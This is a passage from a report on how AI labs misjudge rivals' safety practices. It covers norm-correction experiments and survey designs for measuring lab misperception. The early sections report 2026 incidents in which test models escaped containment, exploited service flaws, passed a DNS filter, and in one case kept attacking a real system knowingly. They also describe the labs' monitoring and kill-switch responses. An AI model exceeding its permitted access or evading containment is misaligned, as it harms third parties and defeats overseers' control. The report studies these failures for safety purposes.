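|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited unknown flaws in an internal service | Hugging Face, and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal | 21 July |
| Anthropic | A configuration error left access open | Three organisations | 30 July |
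| Meta | A configuration error left access open | One company | 5 August |

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it believed this itself. If a rival had asked in June whether Anthropic sealed these tests off from the internet, Anthropic might well have given a false answer in good faith. Better communication between labs would not have corrected this error, because somebody had to examine the records. Anthropic did so only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to.

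This makes the episode good evidence that one lab's disclosure can change what another lab does. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began the review and urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Meta's motive is harder to establish. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* attributed the story to unnamed people familiar with the matter, so Meta may have been responding to the press more than to its rivals.

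After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's disclosure brought the total to three, but two involved the same outside firm and may share a cause. The disclosures show that some labs had false beliefs about their containment, but not how common such beliefs are. Other labs' silence is hard to interpret, because a lab with nothing to report may have searched carefully or not searched at all.

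The labs also described the failures in ways that suited them. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then said its own incidents differed because it had found them itself and its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. Those differences are real, but by Anthropic's own account, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

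Politicians were less willing to treat the matter as a vendor's mistake. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned whether Meta's own containment and monitoring were adequate and asked how the company authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

#### What changed

OpenAI strengthened its practice in stages, and its first changes were not enough. Alongside its August pause, it began requiring monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

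TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September another research model escaped containment through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company rebuilt its training and testing environments to work offline and had its strongest models attack them. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, so OpenAI could strengthen its defences before relying on them. By November, OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also required a review before staff could use a research model and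 another before its public release.

A rival that had copied OpenAI's August controls would have adopted a standard that OpenAI itself judged inadequate within weeks. Anthropic promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and to check its vendors more rigorously, and it began discussing an outside review with METR. Both labs moved towards closer monitoring, but they had suffered similar failures, so each might have done so regardless of the other's standard.

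### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, between OpenAI's two containment failures, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Employees at several labs had made a similar appeal in an open letter in July.

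The labs had done little to match these words. OpenAI paused in August in response to its own models. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful.

The statements are therefore mainly evidence about the expected standard. They suggest that the leaders of four competing labs think a responsible industry would move more slowly, and because the leaders spoke in public, that view is now closer to common knowledge. The statements do not show that any of the leaders had previously misjudged the others, since a leader can support a slowdown that includes every lab while sharing Karnofsky's doubt that any lab would pause alone.

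The statements also don't show whether the labs are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since the leaders would have reason to sound supportive in both. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, which is also consistent with either game.

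Some leaders also stood to gain commercially. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety ranking, and former employees complained to The Verge that the company was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown at the frontier could help it catch up. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that, days after Amodei's call, Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release. This would extend the 2025 exercise to unreleased models. It could correct many mistaken beliefs about safety, but it would also give every participant an early look at competitors' products.

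Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If he is right, the leaders' agreement reflects a shared commercial interest more than a shared view of responsible practice. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since rules written by larger competitors could burden Cohere. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings about AI irresponsible, but a slowdown could reduce his company's hardware sales. Anyone who took the four leaders' statements as the view of the whole industry would have overestimated how much the industry agreed.

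A lab's sacrifices are better evidence than its endorsements, but their timing can mislead. OpenAI halted its most advanced training eight days after Amodei's call, and a rival could easily have read this as a response. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's incident report linked the halt to the escape on 20 September. A week into the halt, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It has also promised in a policy statement to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". The eleven-day halt in frontier training shows that OpenAI will make a substantial sacrifice when its own containment fails, but whether it would make a similar one because its rivals had agreed to do the same remains untested.

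## Experiments on following and correcting perceived norms

Nobody has tested whether an AI lab becomes more careful when it learns that its rivals are careful. Researchers have run similar experiments on people outside the labs, either by letting them compete or by telling them what others actually do and think.

### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more per round, whatever the rival did: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance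 of being the last.

The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied got 50 each. Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

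Under these rules, a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length, would be:

| Choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always Safe, rival Unsafe once | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the 60% and 90% groups, two players do much better if both always play Safe than if both always play Unsafe, but either can turn a tie into a win by playing Unsafe once. In the 10% group, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so Unsafe play there was not a failure to cooperate.

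Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

The researchers then added the 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But the groups played on different dates and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was not statistically significant.

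#### Following the rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's previous move. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the gap between the companies was average, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61 in a logistic regression). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

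This looks like conditional cooperation, but the evidence is weaker than a confirmed prediction. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe, the coefficient is only 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also warn that neither figure isolates the effect of the rival's last move. An aggressive player may provoke a rival into choosing Unsafe and then choose Unsafe again as planned, which would look like a response to the rival.

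The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. Among players who had just chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

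#### A version that would test misperception

After every round, players saw their rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so they could be wrong about the rival's next move but not its past ones. Labs rarely see one another this clearly. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about whether people match a rival's carelessness, but none about what happens when they only imagine it. The researchers asked players whether they had expected their rival to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but only at the end and as an open question.

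An added treatment could fill this gap. Players would see a report of their rival's last move that was wrong one time in five, and they would know the error rate. Before each round, they would guess the rival's actual last move and earn a small bonus if they were right. A computer would choose the errors at random, so among players whose rivals had chosen Safe, researchers could compare those who saw a false report of Unsafe with those who saw the truth. Any difference in their next move would come from the mistaken belief.

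The researchers would also have to hide each round's earnings and the rival's progress until the end, because a Safe player who earned 0.6 instead of 1 would know that the rival had chosen Unsafe. Halfway through, they could show the true record to a random half of the pairs. This would test whether seeing it reassures overly suspicious players and whether it makes overly trusting players less careful.

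### How lopsided misperceptions are, and how far they can be corrected

Economists have tried correcting beliefs outside the laboratory, though seldom among competitors. The review by Bursztyn and Yang covers 434 beliefs about other people and finds that most people who are wrong usually err in the same direction. Similar numbers of people guessed too high and too low in only about a tenth of cases. In almost half, one group was more than 2.5 times as large as the other. In the United States, for example, 11 times as many people overestimated the share of immigrants as underestimated it.

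Labs' errors about their rivals are more dangerous for a shared standard when they mostly run in one direction. If all labs are too pessimistic, they may all drop a practice, as in the threshold model. When some are too optimistic, they may keep the practice going long enough for the pessimists to notice.

Truthful information moved beliefs in the intended direction in every study but one, and at least halfway to the truth in about 40% of the studies.

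Behaviour changed less. Bursztyn and Yang measure the change with a persuasion rate, which is the percentage of people who do something because of the information, among those who would not otherwise have done it. If 20% of an uninformed group and 28% of an informed group sign a petition, the rate is 8/80, or 10%. About a third of the studies found rates above 10%, and nearly all of those measured behaviour immediately. Many studies that measured it later found rates close to zero. The effects may have faded, but the later studies also looked more often at political behaviour, which may be harder to change.

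#### Saudi men and their wives' jobs

One experiment in the review followed people for months. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives work. The men came in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and the average guess was 63%. In the notation for misperception, *s* = 0.87, *b* = 0.63 and *e* = −0.24.

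The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the figure, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who had. The persuasion rate was therefore 8.5/76.5, or 11%.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and reached about three-quarters of them.

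| What husbands reported about their wives | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The differences in applications and interviews were statistically significant, but the difference in employment was not. The persuasion rate was 11% for applications but only 2% for employment. Getting a job also requires an employer, so a husband's change of mind is not enough. The men who had seen the figure still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support, so the correction had lasted.

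The men might have overstated their own support to please the researchers, which would make the misperception look larger than it was. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a list experiment in a separate national survey. Some men saw a list of political positions and reported only how many they supported. Others did the same with a list that also included support for women working. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of men who support women working, without exposing any one man's answer. That share was 80%, close to the 82% who expressed support when asked directly.

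#### Americans and climate change

*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 8,000 American adults. In it, 62% said they tried to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that only 51% did. They underestimated agreement that people should try by even more, guessing 61% when the actual figure was 79%.

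The researchers told some people the true figure for practice, others the true figure for opinion, and a third group neither. Everyone then divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choices of 25 people picked at random. The group told neither figure gave $249 on average. Learning the figure for practice raised average donations by $12 (about 5%), and learning the figure for opinion raised them by $16 (about 6%). People made their choices within minutes of the correction, so the experiment did not measure how long its effect lasts.

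People who learned how many others act also came to think that more people believe one should act, and those who learned how many believe one should act came to think that more people do. If labs reason similarly, learning that their rivals give outside testers little time would also lower their estimate of how much time a lab is expected to give.

People who misjudge others on one question may still be right about a closely related one. Americans estimated roughly correctly, or slightly overestimated, how many others use green electricity and support climate action politically. In *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, students in Riyadh underestimated support for women's work but showed markedly different patterns on questions about its effects on the family. So a survey that found labs misjudge one another on outside testing would not show that they do so on security or pauses.

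### Guessing what others do without seeing it

Some of these mistakes may arise because people don't discuss the subject. Saudi men who often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives had very small misperceptions, while those who rarely discussed it had very large ones. This is only a correlation, and men who already knew that others agreed with them may have found the subject easier to raise.

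People who can't observe others may also judge what others would do by what they would do themselves. *Norm misperceptions in social dilemmas* (Briscese, Grignani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,020 Italians in the spring of 2020, as the country's first COVID-19 lockdown ended, about eleven activities, from eating out to going to church. People who were willing to do something themselves were more likely to think that most others would do it too. Respondents also saw themselves as more cautious than others. On average, 43% were willing to take part in an activity, but 65% thought that most people would.

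By December, people's own preferences had less influence on their beliefs about others, but the gap they saw between themselves and others had grown. They reported taking part in 40% of the activities and said that most people had taken part in 79%. Some may have understated their own participation, which would exaggerate the gap.

A lab in the same position might assume that its rivals' practice is similar to its own but somewhat worse. If it tests for three weeks, it might guess that others test for two. It would then treat each of its own improvements as evidence that others had improved too, while still thinking itself more careful. Time alone might not correct this, since the Italians' belief that others were less cautious grew over the months.

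### Doctors' prescriptions and the risk of slackening

Doctors resemble lab staff more closely than survey respondents do, because they make expert decisions and have professional reputations to protect. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice* (Hallsworth et al., 2016) tested a letter from England's chief medical officer to doctors at practices in the top fifth of antibiotic prescribing for their area. The letter told them that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics per head. Over the next six months, practices that received the letter prescribed about 3% fewer antibiotics than similar practices that did not.

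The effect was small, but it came from a single letter and was measured in prescription records rather than doctors' self-reports. The comparison with peers may not explain all of it, because the letter also suggested ways to prescribe less and showed doctors that a senior official was watching.

The letter went only to heavy prescribers, so nobody learned that they were doing better than average. Learning this can make people do worse, as Schultz and colleagues (2007) found in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They told households in a Californian town how much electricity they and their neighbours used. Households above the average cut their use by about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, but those below it increased theirs by about 0.9. This increase nearly disappeared when the researchers added a smiling face to the message for households below the average,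 to show that using less was good as well as unusual.

The Saudi and American experiments found no significant drop in sign-ups or donations when people who had overestimated others learned the true figure. But only 126 of the Saudi men had overestimated support. Their sign-up rate was 31% without the correction and 28% with it, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 13. The result is therefore consistent with a fall as large as the 12-point rise among the other men. Among Americans who had not underestimated how many others act, learning the true figure raised donations by an estimated $5, with a range from a fall of $10 to a rise of $20. That range excludes a fall as large as the $15 rise among people who had guessed too low, but not a smaller one.

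The most careful labs would have the most room to slacken. A lab that gives outside testers more than five weeks, as xAI reported doing with Grok 4, could take its rivals' shorter testing periods as permission to give three. An industry body that published only the average could therefore lead some labs to shorten their testing periods while leading others to lengthen them. It could reduce that risk by also publishing how long labs think the testing period should be, which would serve roughly the same purpose as the smiling face.

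### From individuals to labs

People commonly misjudge others, and credible information usually moves their beliefs closer to the truth. Both findings hold across many countries and topics, so they probably apply to some extent to people who work at labs. The size of the errors at labs is much harder to infer. Of the 53 studies in the main part of Bursztyn and Yang's analysis, only two surveyed company managers or chief executives, and none concerned rivals' safety precautions. Journals may also prefer studies that find mistakes, which could inflate the published errors. A lab also has only a handful of rivals, so it can learn about each one instead of guessing a percentage.

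The effects on behaviour apply least to AI labs. The Saudi men gave up a $5 gift card, and the Americans gave away money that researchers had just handed them. A lab that delays a release could lose customers, investors and staff. In the threshold model, the more a lab stands to lose by being careful, the more of its rivals it must believe are careful before it joins them, so a correction that changes a small decision might not change a large one. Several people may also have to agree to the delay, and the correction might have reached only one of them.

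Labs may face a harder problem than Saudi men did. The men held back largely because they feared that other men would disapprove, so a man who privately learned that others approved could act alone. A lab that fears criticism for being too cautious, for instance from investors, might respond the same way. But a lab that fears losing ground to its rivals needs them to act too, and learning that they privately favour longer tests would not guarantee that they will run them.

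Corrections would also be harder to make credible. The Saudi men answered anonymously, and neutral researchers counted the answers. Labs would know that their answers could influence competitors, so a lab that wanted its rivals to slow down would have a reason to exaggerate its caution, and the rivals would have a reason to suspect that it had. Anonymity also protects less in a small group. If a published count showed that five of six labs favoured a practice, the lab that opposed it would know how the others had answered. Lawyers might object to sharing the most useful facts, such as planned release dates, because doing so could reveal trade secrets or look like collusion.

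Even a successful correction could be hard to detect. The rise of 8.5 percentage points among the Saudi men would be less than one lab out of nine, so a trial with whole labs as its subjects could not measure an effect of that size. Persuading even one lab could still matter. In the six-lab example of the threshold model, a practice kept by only three labs disappears, but if a correction persuades a fourth to keep it, the other two follow.

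## Surveys, and how a lab's misperception could be measured

Correcting a lab's mistaken belief about its rivals requires knowing what the lab believes and what the rivals do. Researchers have surveyed AI companies and their staff about their own practices and opinions, but no published survey appears to have asked them about one another.

### What surveys have asked

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from the spring of 2023, before any lab had published a safety framework. It asked experts what labs should do if they are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey went to 92 experts, and 51 replied (55%). Of them, 25 worked at AI labs, and most of the others were academics or worked for nonprofits and think tanks. Respondents rated up to 50 practices from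 −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The average rating was 1.39, and no practice was opposed by a majority. Outside audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities and pre-release risk assessments were each supported by 98% of respondents. Lab staff were the most supportive group overall, but not on telling governments before a release.

| What labs should do | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
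|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices (average) | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Accept scrutiny from other labs | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Notify a government before deploying one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Only the differences in the first row, between lab staff and each of the other groups, were statistically significant. Those differences are less certain than they look, because the test seems to have counted every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens. The reported test statistic for lab staff and academics is 325,295, but the maximum possible when comparing 25 people with 13 is 325.

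Schuett and colleagues mainly chose people with a record of work on safety and governance, so other lab employees might have been less supportive of the practices. They also suspect that describing the practices in abstract terms raised agreement. For example, a lab that gives auditors three days and a lab that gives them a month could both support "third-party model audits".

The survey is evidence of the expected standard in 2023, but it did not measure second-order beliefs. It could have done so by also asking, for each practice, what share of the other respondents would agree. If respondents had guessed 70% for outside audits, the error *e* = *b* − *s* would have been 0.70 − 0.98 = −0.28.

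Notifying other labs had the lowest average rating of the practices in Schuett and colleagues' survey. They suggest that some respondents may have thought it infeasible rather than undesirable. These respondents may have assumed that rivals would refuse to take part, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

Later surveys have covered other subjects. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how their employers evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public yet. xAI's safety framework provides for surveys of its employees about future progress in AI, such as benchmark results. This is the only provision for employee surveys that Stelling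 and colleagues found in the twelve frameworks they assessed.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a broader survey, asking experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies look promising. It predicts contradictory answers but expresses hope for some unexpected common ground. Because these experts would also give only their own views, the survey could find common ground without showing whether either side already knew of it.

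#### The company questionnaire

In April, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies 35 questions for its 2026 index. Sixteen were about whistleblowing and six were about outside testing before release. One was a question of opinion, on whether the company agreed with three principles for keeping a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI endorsed one of the three. None of the questions were about a company's rivals.

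Companies could skip questions, and only two of the four that reported outside testing said how long their testers had access. The institute could not verify the replies, and some are hard to interpret. For example, when asked whether it had changed its model after the final safety tests, Google DeepMind chose the option that it had described all such changes in the model's documentation. But it then explained that it had left some very minor changes out of the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that an earlier report on 3.0 Pro, its last "new" flagship, gave more detail.

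The same explanation, including the reference to 3.1 Pro, appears under OpenAI's name in the published answers, apparently through an editing mistake. A rival that trusted this entry would attribute Google DeepMind's answer to OpenAI, so even a survey meant to make labs' practices visible can create false beliefs about those practices.

#### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, lab employees published an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324.

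*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), posted online, includes a copy of the first day's list, which gives the signatories' employers. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 worked at other companies. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. About a quarter (267) signed anonymously.

These figures count declared views, so they don't show what share of lab staff hold those views. Some employees may have refused to sign, and others may never have seen the letter. Anthropic's staff supplied 47% of the signatures, perhaps because more of them agreed or because their chief executive had made it safe to sign. The count is also weak evidence of what the signatories would accept. The Decoder points out that the letter does not call for a pause and that the signatories disagree with one another.

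The letter describes a competitive problem in which every company faces pressure not to slow down alone. But an employee could sign it whether or not they thought rivals' staff felt the same way. Researchers could have learned more by asking employees, just before publication, how many people at each rival lab would sign. The letter has since changed the beliefs this question would have measured, because anyone can now look up the count.

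### Evidence from scientists and managers

News reports occasionally show what people at labs think of their rivals. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Fortune (2026) described a theory behind the race to build powerful AI first, which is that no rival will act as responsibly as one's own company. If several labs believe this, at most one of them can be right. Researchers could therefore detect some misperception without inspecting any lab. If four of six labs ranked themselves as the most careful, at least three would be wrong, unless they meant different things by "careful".

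Scientists seem to have a similarly low opinion of their peers. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries surveyed 3,247 American scientists for *Normative Dissonance in Science* (2007). Most endorsed the traditional ideals of research, such as sharing results openly. They rated themselves as closer to those ideals than other scientists, who they thought typically broke them more than they kept them. If the respondents were typical of their fields, some must have rated themselves too highly or their colleagues too harshly, but the ratings alone don't show which.

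People can also misjudge their own organisation. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers score manufacturing firms on specific management practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets. They also asked managers how well run their firm was overall. The managers' ratings were barely correlated with the interviewers' scores. A lab that is wrong about its own practice will also misjudge how it compares with its rivals.

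Labs' descriptions of themselves also differ from outside assessments. The Future of Life Institute asked each company how fully it had implemented its safety framework, and a panel of outside experts separately graded the frameworks.

| Company | Implementation, by its own account | Panel's grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Full | C |
| Anthropic | Substantial | B− |
| Meta | Substantial | C− |
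| OpenAI | In progress | C+ |

This result is weaker than Bloom and Van Reenen's because the two columns measure different things. A company can fully implement a modest framework. OpenAI's lower self-rating could reflect a more demanding framework, slower work or a more candid reply.

Sometimes people in AI don't know enough about others' practice to form a belief about it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, standard tests of how often a model behaves unsafely. The developers often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Those who worked in industry relied on internal tests instead. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a survey should let people answer "I don't know" to questions about their rivals.

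### A workable measurement

To measure misperception, a researcher could question about five people at each lab, including those who decide on releases. Each practice would need a precise definition, such as giving at least one independent tester 20 business days with a model before its public release. The researcher would then ask four things:

- Did your lab do this for its latest flagship model?
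- How likely is it that each of your rivals did?
- Should a lab do this?
- What will most people at the other labs answer to the question of whether a lab should?

For *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries, likewise asking them for their own view and then for a guess about others' views. They also compared two wordings of the guess: how many people "would say that they agree" with a policy, and how many "would truly agree". The guesses hardly differed between the two wordings. They might differ at labs, since companies have commercial reasons to sound responsible, so it would be worth using both wordings there.

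Rewards can make people think harder about their guesses, but the researcher has to choose the payment rule carefully. Suppose someone gives a probability *r* that a rival kept the practice. The researcher could pay

$100 × [1 − (*x* − *r*)²],

where *x* is 1 if the rival kept it and 0 if it did not. A respondent who believes the chance is 70% can expect $79 by saying so. Saying 50% would bring an expected $75, and saying 100% would bring $70. Honesty pays best.

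The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a different reward for the question about what other people will answer. People rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one in the group. This gives them a reason to report the norm they think others recognise, even if they disagree with it. At labs, though, respondents might all choose the answer that sounds most like official policy, because they expect everyone else to do the same.

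To know which guesses were wrong, the researcher would also need to check what each lab actually did. Outside assessors with access to a lab's records could do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses similar third-party assessments.

### An example with six labs

Suppose that labs A to D keep a practice and labs E and F do not. For each of labs A to D, three of its five rivals keep the practice, so the true share is 0.6. For E and F, four of the five rivals keep it, so the true share is 0.8.

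| Lab | Keeps the practice | True share of rivals (*s*) | Lab's guess (*b*) | Error (*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| D | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| E | No | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| F | No | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The errors add up to −1.6, so the mean error is −1.6/6, or −0.27. On average, a lab overlooks between one and two careful rivals. Without their signs, the errors add up to 2.0, so the mean absolute error is 0.33. It is larger because C's optimism no longer offsets some of the others' pessimism. A researcher should report both figures, because if three labs were too high by 0.4 and three too low by 0.4, the mean error would be zero although every lab was badly wrong.

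The two labs that don't keep the practice, E and F, are the most mistaken, with an average error of −0.5 against −0.15 for the rest. This would fit false consensus, since both seem to assume that others behave as they do. But with so few labs it could easily be chance, and D, which keeps the practice, guessed as low as F.

A correction might also persuade E and F to resume the practice, if they dropped it because they thought it was rare. But if C keeps the practice only when it believes at least 70% of its rivals do, it would stop on learning that the figure is 60%. A, B and D would then each have two careful rivals instead of three. Before publishing the results, a researcher should therefore also ask how many careful rivals each lab would need to see to follow the practice itself.

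A researcher who knew how many labs keep the practice could calculate the mean error without knowing which lab made which guess. The true shares in the table average 0.67, which is also the share of all six labs that keep the practice (4/6). The two figures always match because each lab that keeps the practice counts as a rival of every other lab. The average guess is 0.4, so the mean error is 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27.

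### Obstacles and possible answers

#### Very few labs

Six labs are too few for most statistical tests, but they could be almost the entire group of interest, and the researcher would then be describing that group rather than estimating something larger from a sample. A lab's refusal to take part is a bigger danger. If F did not answer and nobody knew whether it kept the practice, the mean error for the other five labs would be −0.2 if F did not keep it and −0.4 if it did. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, four of nine companies did not reply.

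Asking about more practices would provide more data. Six labs judging five rivals each would produce 30 judgements about one practice and 300 about ten, though judgements from the same lab would tend to err together. With ten practices, a researcher could also look for a pattern that Bursztyn and colleagues found across countries, where people tended to overestimate how many others held the less common view. If labs did the same, they would overestimate how common rare practices are and underestimate how common widespread ones are. For instance, practices that 20%, 50% and 80% of labs keep might draw average guesses of 35%, 50% and 65%. If a survey asked only about the most common practice, these labs would seem to underestimate their rivals in general.

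#### Strategic replies

A lab has reasons to exaggerate how careful it is. If E falsely claimed to keep the practice and the researcher believed the claim, five of the six labs would seem to keep it, and the mean error would look like 0.4 − 0.83 = −0.43 instead of −0.27. The labs would seem more pessimistic than they are, and a correction based on the survey would be false. Independent checks would solve this problem for practice but not for opinion, because nobody can inspect what a person thinks a lab ought to do. For opinion, the researcher could compare a lab's official answers with anonymous answers from its staff and treat a large gap as a warning.

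Rewards may do little to make respondents guess honestly. An executive who hopes rivals will slow down will not change an answer for $100. The reward is more likely to work on staff who have no stake in the result but might otherwise answer carelessly.

#### Confidentiality

AIWI's survey shows how researchers can protect the staff who respond. It does not record IP addresses or rank companies, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels it can verify and asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer.

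A survey of misperception could borrow most of this, but it would have to count each lab equally. If thirty people at Anthropic and two at Meta answered, the average would mostly reflect the beliefs of Anthropic's staff. The researcher could give every lab the same number of single-use codes, without recording who used which, and follow up until a similar number of people from each lab had answered.

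Labs have secrets to protect, and with so few labs, even a published total could reveal some of them. Asking only about models already on the market would at least keep launch plans out of the survey. Labs might also accept some disclosure if they received comparable information in return. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists sharing incidents and near-misses as one way labs could cooperate, and they could use the same channels to share answers about testing.

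#### Vague practices

Small differences in definition can change the result. Suppose D gave its testers 18 business days and the survey's threshold was 20. D would then count as not keeping the practice, and the true share would fall to 0.4 for A, B and C and to 0.6 for D, E and F. With the same guesses, the mean error would shrink from −0.27 to −0.10, and A and B would be exactly right. Asking for the number of days, instead of yes or no, would let the researcher recalculate the errors under several definitions.

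Some practices are harder to quantify. Li and colleagues interviewed benchmark developers, who described how difficult it is to get people, even psychiatrists, to agree on what counts as harm. Labs could likewise know exactly how a rival ran a test and still disagree about whether it was "adequate". A survey should therefore ask about the facts of a test separately from its quality.

#### Disagreement inside a lab

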